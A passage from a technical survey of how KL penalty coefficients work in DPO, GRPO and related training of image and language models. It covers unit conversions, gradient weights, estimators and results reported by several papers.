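DMPO also needs Jensen's inequality, but its loss is convex only for logits between −0.28 and 7.90 at that α. The derivation assumes that the logits stay in that range, which is doubtful when the value from a single step is multiplied by T. In the Linear-DPO paper's comparison using Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO beat Diffusion-DPO on PickScore for all three sets of prompts but scored lower on HPSv2 for two of them. Li and colleagues copied DMPO's scores from the DMPO paper, so the test conditions may have differed.

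### Converting a coefficient of 2,500

For a model with known noise levels, the weights make it possible to turn β̄ back into an approximate price per nat. Take the example of β̄ = 2,500 and T = 1,000 from Li and colleagues, and apply it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries. The conversion rests on four assumptions:

1. The coefficient of 2,500 multiplies the whole error gap, with no further factor.
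2. The model predicts noise and uses the Stable Diffusion schedule above, with w_t = g_t² / (2 · s_t²).
3. The error gap is unrelated to w_t across steps, so the average weight can stand in for the individual ones.
4. The difference of ELBOs equals the log-ratio.

The average of w_t over the 1,000 steps is 0.0065. Zhu and colleagues use a slightly different weight, based on the noise level before each step instead of after it. Their weight is infinite at the final denoising step, but its average over the other steps is also about 0.0065. Multiplying this average by T gives 6.5 nats per unit of the error gap, when the errors are summed over the latent.

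The sum of the step weights w_t barely depends on the number of steps T. With twice as many steps over the same range of noise, each step adds about half as much noise and w_t falls by about half. The sum is roughly half the drop in the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which goes from 7.1 at the first step to −5.4 at the last. The small step weights therefore cancel most of the factor T, which would otherwise be a reason for coefficients in the thousands.

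If the errors are summed, then

β = 2,500 / 6.5 ≈ 385

If they are averaged over the latent, the same error gap is 16,384 times smaller, and

β = 2,500 / (6.5 × 16,384) ≈ 0.023

The formulas in the papers use the summed error, but the released code for VeRL-Omni (Bytedance, 2026) averages it. It squares the difference between the prediction and the target, flattens each latent into a single row and takes the mean. According to a comment, the code is adapted from Hugging Face's diffusers, a widely used library for diffusion models, so other projects may well average the error too.

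The size of the error gap also suggests that the error is averaged over entries rather than summed. At β̄ = 2,500, a 73% preference requires a gap of −0.0004. That is a small but plausible change in the average error per entry, but it would be far too small to matter in a summed error, which would be about 16,384 for a network that always predicted zero noise.

If the error is averaged over entries, the coefficient of 2,500 is the product of a β of 0.023, 6.5 nats per unit of error, and 16,384 entries. The number of entries accounts for nearly all of the apparent difference from text. A β of 0.023 is within the range that developers use for language models, though somewhat below the usual 0.1. At 0.023, a 73% preference corresponds to a gap of about 43 nats, compared with 10 nats at 0.1. On this reading, the image model can move further from its reference than a typical language model can,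 even though its coefficient is thousands of times larger.

The result holds only on average over steps. With averaged errors, the implied β is 0.0003 at step 1, 0.003 at step 10, 0.023 at step 100, 0.047 at step 400 and 0.025 at step 1,000. The effective penalty per nat is therefore much lower than 0.023 if training mostly changes how the model handles nearly clean images, and up to twice 0.023 if training mostly changes the middle of the path.

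VeRL-Omni's β multiplies only half the error gap, so a developer has to enter 5,000 to get a scaled coefficient of 2,500. Entering 2,500 gives a β of 0.012.

The implied β also falls as latents get larger. SDXL's latent has 65,536 entries at full resolution, so a scaled coefficient of 2,500 with averaged errors corresponds to a β of about 0.006. The conversion is rougher for flow matching because it depends on g. With the lowest possible weight, (1 − t)/t, and 1,000 equal steps, the total is again about 6.5 nats per unit of summed velocity error. VeRL-Omni's default of 2,000 is a scaled coefficient of 1,000 after the halving. On a latent with 16 × 128 × 128 entries, that gives a β of about 0.0006, so a 73% preference takes about 1,700 nats. Any other choice of g gives more nats per unit of error and therefore a smaller implied β.

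## What the coefficient does in a finite training run

At VeRL-Omni's default setting, the model needs a gap of roughly 1,700 nats to express a 73% preference, but training may end before it reaches that gap. Developers usually stop after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, whether or not the model has reached the optimum. How far it has moved by then depends on the size of the updates, which β also affects.

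### The gradient weight

Write u for the preference logit, which is β times the log-ratio gap. The loss for a pair is −log σ(u), and its slope with respect to u is −σ(−u). Widening the gap by 1 nat raises u by β, so the slope with respect to the gap is β times as large. An update by plain gradient descent therefore changes the model's parameters by

learning rate × β · σ(−β × gap) × gradient of the gap

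The middle factor is the gradient weight. The β in front scales the update, and the β inside the sigmoid sets how soon the weight shrinks as the gap grows. The weight starts at β/2 and halves when the gap reaches 1.1/β, which is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01.

For a language model with β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.027 at a gap of 10 nats. For an image model with a scaled coefficient of 2,500, it starts at 1,250 and falls to about 190 when the error gap reaches −0.001. The image weight has fallen by 85% and the text weight by 46% because the image logit is 2.5 and the text logit is 1. At a gap of 25 nats, the text logit would also be 2.5, and the text weight would also have fallen by 85%.

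The starting values of 1,250 and 0.05 are in different units. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with averaged errors, one unit of error is about 106,000 nats, so 1,250 becomes 0.012 per nat, about a quarter of the 0.05 used for text.

With plain gradient descent, a larger β moves the model further in a short run and less far in a long one. Suppose one output in a pair always wins, and each update widens the gap by the gradient weight, in nats. The gap then grows as follows:

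| Updates | Gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | Gap at β = 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 9.8 |
| 20,000 | 53 | 79 |
| 200,000 | 76 | 290 |

### Learning rates and optimizers

Lowering β slows training because it makes each update smaller and widens the gap needed for a given preference. Together, these effects make the logit's progress per update proportional to the learning rate times β². *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) also finds that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/β² in a simplified model with one adjustable number per output. Under this rule, a developer who divides β by 10 has to multiply the learning rate by 100 to fit the preferences equally fast.

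Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW largely remove the effect of the β in front of the gradient. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator do too, and the step stays the same. This cancellation fails only when gradients are so small that a tiny constant in the denominator dominates. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) estimates that for one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, AdamW's first steps shrink by half when β is about 0.0000007, far below any value in ordinary use.

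With AdamW, β mainly controls how soon each pair loses influence relative to the others, while the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the model moves. Each update changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. At a learning rate of 10^-8, a common order of magnitude for image models, 1,000 updates can change a parameter by only about 0.00001.

Gradient clipping also weakens the link between β and the size of the updates, because it shortens any gradient above a set length to that length. Once β is large enough for every gradient to exceed the limit, raising it further doesn't change the clipped length. Clipping can also hide the fading of the weights. If the weight on every pair falls from 1,250 to 190 but the gradient still exceeds the limit, the update is as long as before.

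*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 that varied β and the learning rate separately. ImageReward, like PickScore, is an automatic preference score.

| Learning rate | β | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 5,000 | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| 10^-8 | 1,000 | 21.26 | 0.23 |
| 5 × 10^-8 | 5,000 | 19.75 | −0.39 |

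Dividing β by five would let the model move much further at the optimum, but here it made little difference. Multiplying the learning rate by five ruined the model. In this range, the learning rate seems to have limited the model's movement much more than β did.

### Realised KL and implied KL

With plain gradient descent, lowering β can reduce the realised KL. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, at a fixed learning rate. The table gives results from each setting's best epoch, with the average preference logit in the last column.

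| β | KL per token (nats) | Mean gap (nats) | β × mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 3.0 |

The KL peaked near β = 0.0025 and was lower on both sides. At β = 0.0005, where the penalty was weakest, the model had barely begun to fit the preferences, and its average logit corresponded to a 50.2% preference.

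Kruzhilov explains the peak by assuming that a pair stops contributing once its gradient weight falls below a threshold τ, which stands for noise, a falling learning rate and the limited number of updates. Setting β · σ(−β × gap) equal to τ gives

gap = ln(β/τ − 1) / β

Since the weight starts at β/2, a pair contributes nothing if β is below 2τ. The gap is widest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further. With τ at about 0.0006, the formula fits the shape of the measured curve, but its predicted gaps are about three times the measured averages.

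Above the peak, a smaller β gives a larger KL, but the effect is much weaker than at the optimum. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01 raised the KL about 28-fold, while the variance formula for normally distributed rewards implies a 400-fold increase.

The loss depends only on the logit, which is β times the gap, so it doesn't show how far a model has moved. A logit of 0.5 is a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.01 and 25 nats at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained with both values on UltraFeedback, using twice the learning rate for the smaller one. The validation losses were nearly identical from the first epoch on, but after six epochs the KL per token was 0.81 nats at β = 0.01 and 0.28 at β = 0.02. Their AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 percentage points.

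If β changes during training, its final value doesn't determine the result either. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that two training paths ending at the same β produced models that scored differently on fixed tests of ability.

### Linear-DPO

Li and colleagues developed Linear-DPO because they found three faults in the usual gradient weight for image models. First, a β̄ in the thousands makes updates large and erratic, so developers must use tiny learning rates and gradient clipping. Second, developers can't tune the size of the updates separately from how they fade. Third, the weight fades too early. A language model can stop learning from a pair once it clearly separates the two answers, but Li and colleagues argue that fine visual detail needs small corrections over a long period.

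The second point is consistent with Kruzhilov's analysis. The first is partly a matter of units, because averaging the error over a latent makes its gradient thousands of times smaller. Li and colleagues also train with AdamW, which should cancel most of the effect of a constant factor.

Linear-DPO drops the β̄ in front and uses a straight-line weight:

weight = 0.5 − 0.2u, limited to between 0.01 and 1

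The lower limit ensures that pairs the model already separates still produce a small update. The table compares this weight with the sigmoid at the same logit.

| Logit, u | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid weight | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Linear weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues describe the linear weight as more sustained, but it is smaller than the sigmoid weight for logits between about 1.8 and 4.6. The lower coefficient probably delays the weight's decline more than the linear shape does. At an error gap of −0.001, the usual sigmoid weight with β̄ = 2,500 has fallen to 15% of its starting value. With β̄ = 500, the linear weight is still at 80%, and a sigmoid would be at 76%. Even so, the linear weight gave a higher PickScore than the sigmoid and two other curves when Li and colleagues tested all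 four on part of their data.

They used a learning rate of 5 × 10^-6, which is 500 times the 10^-8 that they criticise. They ran ablations on the shape of the weight, its lower limit, the reference model and β̄, but didn't test removing the factor in front on its own, so it is unclear which change made the higher rate workable.

The main results, scored by the automatic preference model HPSv3, were:

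| Model | Test prompts | Original | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 3.71 | 4.38 | 5.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PartiPrompts | 3.87 | 4.57 | 5.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPDv2 | 5.39 | 7.12 | 11.09 |
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 6.66 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| SDXL | PartiPrompts | 6.43 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| SDXL | HPDv2 | 10.61 | 11.29 | 11.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 7.17 | 7.79 | 8.22 |
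| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | PartiPrompts | 7.74 | 8.13 | 8.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPDv2 | 12.18 | 12.84 | 13.62 |

Linear-DPO did much better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the two nearly tied on SDXL. Its lead there was clearer on ImageReward, at 1.10 against 0.95 for the Pick-a-Pic prompts. If the usual gradient weight were a serious obstacle for image models in general, the difference on SDXL should be larger.

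On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred pictures also beat Diffusion-DPO on all three sets of prompts, so part of Linear-DPO's advantage there may come from moving the model further rather than from the shape of the weight. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Linear-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on 64% of prompts by HPSv3, but on only 50% by CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

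The training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on Pick-a-Pic v2, whose pictures come from older models, both methods lowered its HPSv3 score.

### When the reference model moves

Linear-DPO also updates the reference model after every step:

reference = 0.995 × old reference + 0.005 × current model

The reference therefore trails the model by about 200 updates. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed reference holds the model back once the model is much better than the reference. But references that trailed by only about 10 or 100 updates gave worse results than a fixed one.

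When the reference moves, β no longer sets the penalty for leaving the original model. Suppose a model reaches its optimum, the developer makes it the new reference, and training starts again with the same reward. Each round multiplies the probability of every output by exp(r/β) and rescales, so after k rounds

p_k(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x)

where q is the original model and Z_k(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum of a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end in the same place as one round at 0.01. In effect, β limits how fast the model moves, and the number of rounds determines how far.

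A reference that continuously trails the model has a similar effect. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, two passes through 210,008 pairs in batches of 128 take about 3,300 updates, or 16 times the reference's lag. If the model always stayed at its optimum relative to the moving reference, a β̄ of 500 would by the end of training be equivalent to about 30 relative to the original model. The true figure is probably higher, because the model may not reach that optimum and because Li and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint, which may have come before the end of training.

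Kang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model every 16, 32 or 64 updates. Without a further limit, the model's denoising errors kept growing and its pictures got worse, especially with more frequent replacement. They contrast this with earlier work on language models, where updating the reference tended to bring the reward margin back towards zero.

Their solution was to freeze the reference once it had moved a set distance from the original model. They estimated this distance from how much worse the reference had become at denoising preferred pictures. With this limit, PickScore for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 21.36 to 21.88. After the freeze, β again penalises distance from a fixed model, though not the original one.

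### Lower coefficients in online DPO

In online DPO, the model generates new pairs of outputs as it trains, and a judge picks the better output in each pair. The reference can still be fixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a fixed reference in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where they trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. The judges were language models trained to imitate a larger "gold" evaluator with 32 billion parameters, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. The gold evaluator then rated the trained models on the Elo scale used in chess.

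The experiment tested β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the KL logged with it rose from 0.061 to 0.887. A difference of 765 Elo points means the gold evaluator would prefer the higher-rated model's story about 99% of the time. The rating did not rise at every step, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The lowest β tested gave the highest peak rating, so the optimum could be lower still.

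Raychev and colleagues warn that the original analysis had smoothed these KL values with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short curves through neighbouring points, and that some of the smoothed values were negative. They say the data can't establish the best rating for a given KL or a safe distance from the reference. Taken as rough figures, the values show KL growing about 15-fold while β fell 50-fold. The variance formula would give a 2,500-fold increase, so the realised KL again changed far less than β alone implies.

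The higher-rated stories also may not have been better in every respect. In a related run with a 4-billion-parameter model and judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

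## Per-step penalties in online reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO, unlike online DPO, subtract an explicit penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference at every token or denoising step. Published values of β for this kind of training are mostly between 0.001 and 0.1 for both text and images. The similarity is partly superficial, because the KL at each step depends on how the software estimates it and, for flow models, on how much noise the sampler adds.

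### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The exact KL between two language models' next-token distributions is computable in principle, but with more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary it takes too much memory, as Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-DPPO*. Developers usually estimate it from the one token that the model sampled. If ℓ is that token's log-ratio, log(p/q), the three common estimators are

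- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = exp(−ℓ) + ℓ − 1

GRPO normally uses k3, which is the formula from the LlamaGen experiments in different notation. When tokens are sampled from the trained model, k1 and k3 both average to the KL. This holds for k3 because exp(−ℓ) is q/p, which averages to 1. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the two models are similar.

The table shows the estimators applied to the earlier example, in which the reference model outputs "yes" half the time. Training raises this rate to 55% in one case and 90% in the other.

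| Estimator | Average at 55% | Standard deviation at 55% | Average at 90% | Standard deviation at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0050 | 0.0998 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

For the small change, the noise in k1 is 20 times the quantity it estimates, while k3 is nearly exact. For the large change, k3 loses this advantage because the rare "no" answers give a very large q/p.

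The choice of estimator also changes how strong the penalty is, because training uses the estimate's gradient, not its value. PPO usually subtracts k1 from the reward, which gives the right gradient on average. GRPO puts the estimate directly into the loss and differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed. In the loss, k1 gives no penalty on average, k2 gives the gradient of KL(p ‖ q), and k3 gives the gradient of the reverse direction, KL(q ‖ p).

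The intended penalty and k3 have almost equal slopes when the model is near the reference. At 55% "yes", their slopes with respect to the log-odds of "yes" are 0.0497 and 0.0500, respectively. At 90%, they are 0.20 and 0.40, so at that point a coefficient of 0.1 with k3 pulls the model back as hard as 0.2 would with the intended penalty.

### Averaging over tokens and responses

For text, *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of GRPO as the LlamaGen experiments. It divides both the reward term and the penalty by the number of tokens, so β is still the amount of reward that offsets one nat of KL divergence over the whole response.

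The coefficient has to change if the software averages the penalty over tokens but not the reward. Suppose a response of 500 tokens diverges by 0.02 nats at each token, or 10 nats in total. At β = 0.04, the penalty on the total is 0.4. If a developer instead subtracts the average KL per token from the full reward, the penalty is 0.0008, and β has to rise to 20 to bring it back to 0.4.

Developers can also average the loss over all the tokens in a batch. β then balances reward and penalty within each response as before, but the weight of each response depends on its length. Averaging within each response first gives a token in a 1,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Averaging over the whole batch gives every token the same weight, so long responses have more influence on both the reward and the penalty.

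### The added noise in Flow-GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs variation between attempts and a probability for each step, which a deterministic flow-matching sampler can't readily provide. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) supply both in *Flow-GRPO* with the random process from the conversion of β for flow matching, which adds noise of variance g² per unit of time. Flow-GRPO sets

g = a · √( t / (1 − t) )

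where t runs from 0 for the picture to 1 for pure noise, and a is a noise level, usually 0.7.

A step of length Δt now draws the next latent from a normal distribution with variance g² · Δt. If the trained model's velocity is v_p and the reference model's is v_q, the means of the two distributions differ by

Δt · ( 1 + g² · (1 − t) / (2t) ) · (v_p − v_q)

By the Gaussian formula, the KL is therefore

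KL = ( Δt / (2g²) ) · ( 1 + g² · (1 − t) / (2t) )² · ‖v_p − v_q‖²

The software can compute this exactly by running both networks on the same latent, which avoids the sampling noise of a token estimate. But the result depends on g, as does the earlier weight on velocity errors.

At t = 0.5, g equals a. For a step of length 0.1 with a = 0.7, the means differ by 0.1245 times the velocity difference and the variance is 0.049, so the KL penalty is the squared velocity difference multiplied by 0.1245² / (2 × 0.049), or about 0.16. With a = 0.35, the means differ by 0.106 times the velocity difference and the variance is 0.01225, which raises the multiplier to about 0.46. Halving the noise therefore almost triples the penalty for the same two networks.

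| Noise level, a | KL per unit of squared velocity difference | β with the same effect as 0.04 at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.056 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.0013 |
| 0 | Infinite | None |

Developers choose the noise level, a, for its effect on learning. In an experiment on rendering text in pictures, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that learning was slow at a level of 0.1 and faster at 0.7, with no further benefit at 1.0. Much higher levels ruined the pictures and reduced the reward to zero. Raising a to speed up learning also weakens the penalty, unless the developer raises β too.

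With this choice of g, the KL factor is also proportional to (1 − t)/t. At a given noise level, the same change in velocity adds 81 times as much KL at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. As with diffusion, the number of steps barely affects the KL of the whole path, which is an upper bound on the KL between the finished pictures.

### Results with and without the penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. The first, GenEval, tests whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. The second scores how accurately a sign in the picture shows the requested words, and the third uses PickScore as the reward. For each task they trained one model with a KL penalty and one without, then checked both for side effects on a separate set of prompts, DrawBench. DeQA measures image quality automatically. Higher is better for all scores.

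| Task | Version | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original model | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text in pictures | Original model | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text in pictures | No penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text in pictures | β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | Original model | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
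| PickScore | No penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | β = 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty prevented most of the loss of quality and barely lowered the task score. On the third, quality did not fall even without the penalty, possibly because PickScore measures much the same things as the quality metrics. But variety collapsed, and the unpenalised model produced nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise.

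Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the divergence "small and nearly constant" during training. So 0.04 and 0.01 are the values that kept the divergence steady for this model, noise level and learning rate, not direct judgements of how much reward should offset a nat of divergence. GRPO already divides rewards by their spread, so reward scale alone can't explain why the coefficient for PickScore is four times smaller.

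They also argue that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. The penalised runs took longer but eventually reached about the same task scores as the unpenalised ones and produced better pictures. In the DPO experiments, by contrast, the learning rate and the number of updates limited the model's movement more than β did. If a run continues until the divergence levels off, the penalty has time to balance the reward. However, the evidence comes from one base model, and longer training takes more compute.

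### Image tokens and text with the same coefficient

*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to discrete flow models, which generate tokens by revising many at once over a few steps. Each revision is already random, so the sampler needs no added noise. The paper's main model, FUDOKI, generates pictures as 576 tokens each and answers questions about pictures in text.

Wan and colleagues set β to 0.01 for FUDOKI, both in an image experiment on GenEval and for answering science questions, and for a separate text model that completes film reviews. With the penalty, FUDOKI reached the same GenEval score as without it, 0.93, and did better on most other measures of image quality. Its accuracy on the science questions rose from 75.1% to 81.1%. A single coefficient therefore worked for text and images when both consisted of tokens. But Wan and colleagues report no search over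 β, and their main image results use no penalty.

Their coefficient of 0.01 probably also gives a weaker penalty than 0.01 in ordinary GRPO. They average the log-ratio over all tokens before applying the k3 formula, whereas GRPO applies the formula to each token and averages the results. Positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel when they are averaged first. If 576 tokens have independent log-ratios with a mean of 0.005 nats and a standard deviation of 0.1, GRPO's estimate is about 0.005 and theirs is about 0.00002.

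The printed formula also compares the trained model with the recent copy that generated the samples, not the reference model. This may be a mistake, since the main objective uses the reference model. If the code does the same as the printed formula, β limits how fast the trained model changes rather than how far it moves from the reference.

Wan and colleagues also tried an online form of DPO on FUDOKI, with PickScore as the reward. They set β to 100 divided by the number of steps, or 12.5 for eight steps. This is 1,250 times their GRPO coefficient, even though the model and the type of output were the same. PickScore rose faster than with GRPO at first, then fell steadily after 700 updates.

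### Thresholds and measured divergence

GRPO also limits individual updates by ignoring a sample once the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old models leaves a narrow range. Ping and colleagues argue that this ratio is too noisy for flow models. For a normally distributed step, the variance of the log-ratio is twice the KL. At a KL of 0.5 nats, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 1, so chance alone often changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

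Flow-DPPO replaces the ratio test with the exact KL between the old and new models. Once that KL passes a threshold, the method blocks updates that would move the new model further from the old one. Ping and colleagues set the threshold at 10^-7 for Flow-GRPO's sampler and 10^-6 for another sampler, CPS, and attribute the difference to how each sampler scales the KL. But by their formulas, the scaling factor for CPS is only about 1.4 times as large at t = 0.5, with steps of 0.1 and the noise settings they used, so some of the tenfold difference probably comes from tuning.

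A separate penalty, with coefficient β, discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. In a test of three values of β on the image model FLUX.2 klein, 0.001 reduced early reward hacking and improved the final score on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. Flow-GRPO's coefficients are 10 to 40 times larger, but its sampler, model and rewards are all different. Ping and colleagues don't give β for their main experiments.

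They do report how far the models moved. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval2 alone, the results were:

| Method | Sampler | KL from the reference per step | GenEval2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO's | 0.0023 | 56.6 |
| Flow-DPPO | Flow-GRPO's | 0.0012 | 78.9 |
| Flow-CPS | CPS | 0.0024 | 74.8 |
| Flow-DPPO | CPS | 0.0016 | 84.1 |

Flow-DPPO scored higher under both samplers, usually with less divergence. On FLUX.2 klein with CPS, however, it scored 92.6 against 82.7 for Flow-CPS, but its KL was nearly three times as large.

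These KL values are too small to be totals in nats. On a scale of 0 to 100, raising the average score from the original model's 12.4 to 56.6 requires a divergence of at least 0.55 nats between the two models' pictures. Ten steps of 0.0023 nats add up to only 0.023. The figures are therefore probably averages over the entries of the latent. With 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 entries, 0.0023 per entry is about 150 nats per step.

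If the code averages the log-ratios in the reward term in the same way, the two divisions cancel and β = 0.001 is the penalty per nat. If it averages only the KL term, the penalty per nat is 65,536 times smaller.

### Penalties without the noise variance

Two groups have replaced the KL penalty because its weight is smallest when the latent is noisiest. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how similar images become when they share their first denoising steps. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. They concluded that the KL penalty is weakest during the steps that determine composition and viewpoint, and too strong during those that only refine details.

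They replace the KL penalty with half the squared difference between the two means, without dividing by the variance, and apply it only to the first four steps. Liu, Ye and colleagues simplify the penalty further in UniGRPO, using the squared difference between the velocities.

If the noise follows Flow-GRPO's formula and all steps have equal length, the means always differ by Δt · (1 + a²/2) times the velocity difference, so the two replacements differ only by a constant factor. The table gives the factor that multiplies the squared velocity difference for steps of 0.1.

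| Penalty | t = 0.9, a = 0.7 | t = 0.5, a = 0.7 | t = 0.1, a = 0.7 | t = 0.5, a = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.018 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Half the squared difference in means | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0056 |
| Squared difference in velocities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both replacements for KL, the penalty on velocity and the penalty on the means, stay finite without noise, but they depend on the number of steps in a way that KL does not. For the same change in velocity, doubling the number of steps doubles the total velocity penalty and halves the total penalty on the means. Neither penalty is in nats, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies.

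DiverseGRPO increased a measure of visual diversity by 14% to 19% over Flow-GRPO at similar quality. But Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL term, because the penalty slowed its progress too much for their comparison, so the result can't show that DiverseGRPO's penalty is better than KL. DiverseGRPO also rewards unusual pictures. The paper calls the weight on this reward β and sets it to 0.7, but it isn't a KL coefficient, so a survey of KL coefficients should leave it out.

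UniGRPO more directly compares training with no penalty, a KL penalty and a velocity penalty. Without a penalty, the reward on held-out prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures became oversaturated. With a KL penalty strong enough to slow learning noticeably, grid-like artefacts still appeared by step 250, and the researchers stopped the run. With the velocity penalty, training was stable and textures were realistic. These results support the argument about noisy steps, although the paper uses examples to compare image quality and the KL run was short.

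Ping and colleagues take the opposite view for Flow-DPPO's threshold. They keep the variance in the denominator because small changes in velocity affect the finished picture most at the late steps, where the variance is small. The two sides disagree about which changes to constrain more tightly, and no experiment in these papers compares the two approaches with all else equal.

### Two penalties in one model

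UniGRPO trains a version of ByteDance's Bagel that writes its reasoning about a prompt and then generates a picture by flow matching. A single reward for the finished picture trains both parts. The text and image objectives have equal weight, but Liu, Ye and colleagues set the KL weight for text to 0 and the weight on the squared velocity difference for images to 0.000015.

The image weight looks negligible next to Flow-GRPO's 0.04, but it is in different units. UniGRPO adds noise, at a level of 0.8, only to three of the first five steps out of 25, when the picture is still almost pure noise. If its step lengths follow the usual formula for this setting, the third step starts at t = 0.972 and has a length of 0.015. One unit of squared velocity difference is then worth about 0.0006 nats, so the equivalent β is

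0.000015 / 0.0006 = 0.025

UniGRPO's equivalent KL coefficient falls from about 0.055 at the second step to 0.010 at the fifth. UniGRPO also scales down the reward term at these steps, which makes the effective values 1.2 to 2.4 times higher. The calculation assumes that the code sums or averages over the latent in the same way for the reward and the penalty. If so, the penalty per nat is close to Flow-GRPO's 0.01 to 0.04, even though UniGRPO's published coefficient is roughly a thousand times smaller.

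The zero coefficient for text is harder to interpret, because Liu, Ye and colleagues report no tests of other values. Clipping still limits each text update, and the learning rate for text is 30 times lower than for images. The text still seems to have drifted. In the published examples from before this training, the reasoning is mostly long and detailed. In the four from after it, the reasoning is short and formulaic and always includes a remark about making no changes, although none of the prompts is an editing request. The reward depends only on the picture, so such habits don't lower it unless they make the picture worse.

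## Setting a distance or a margin instead of a coefficient

Flow-GRPO chose β by adjusting it until the KL divergence stayed small and steady. A developer can instead choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to reach it. Other methods replace the reward or the margin with a quantity that has the same meaning across models.

### A budget in nats

A KL budget turns the penalised objective into a constrained one:

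maximise: average of r(x, y), subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ Δ

Here Δ is the budget, in nats, and β becomes the multiplier at which the divergence equals Δ. In the yes-or-no example, a budget of 0.111 nats gives β = 1 when the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 100 when they are 100 and 0. The probability of "yes" is 73% in both cases, so the developer doesn't need to know the scale of the reward.

A budget also nearly determines the trained model. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model stays within the budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible within it, the model's divergence from the optimal model is at most ε/β. At β = 0.1, a model whose average reward falls 0.05 short can diverge by at most 0.5 nats. They apply the budget to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own β. Developers usually limit the average divergence over prompts with a single β, so prompts whose outputs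 vary more in reward use more of the budget.

The idea dates from early work on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore adjusted β at each step with a simple controller:

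error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

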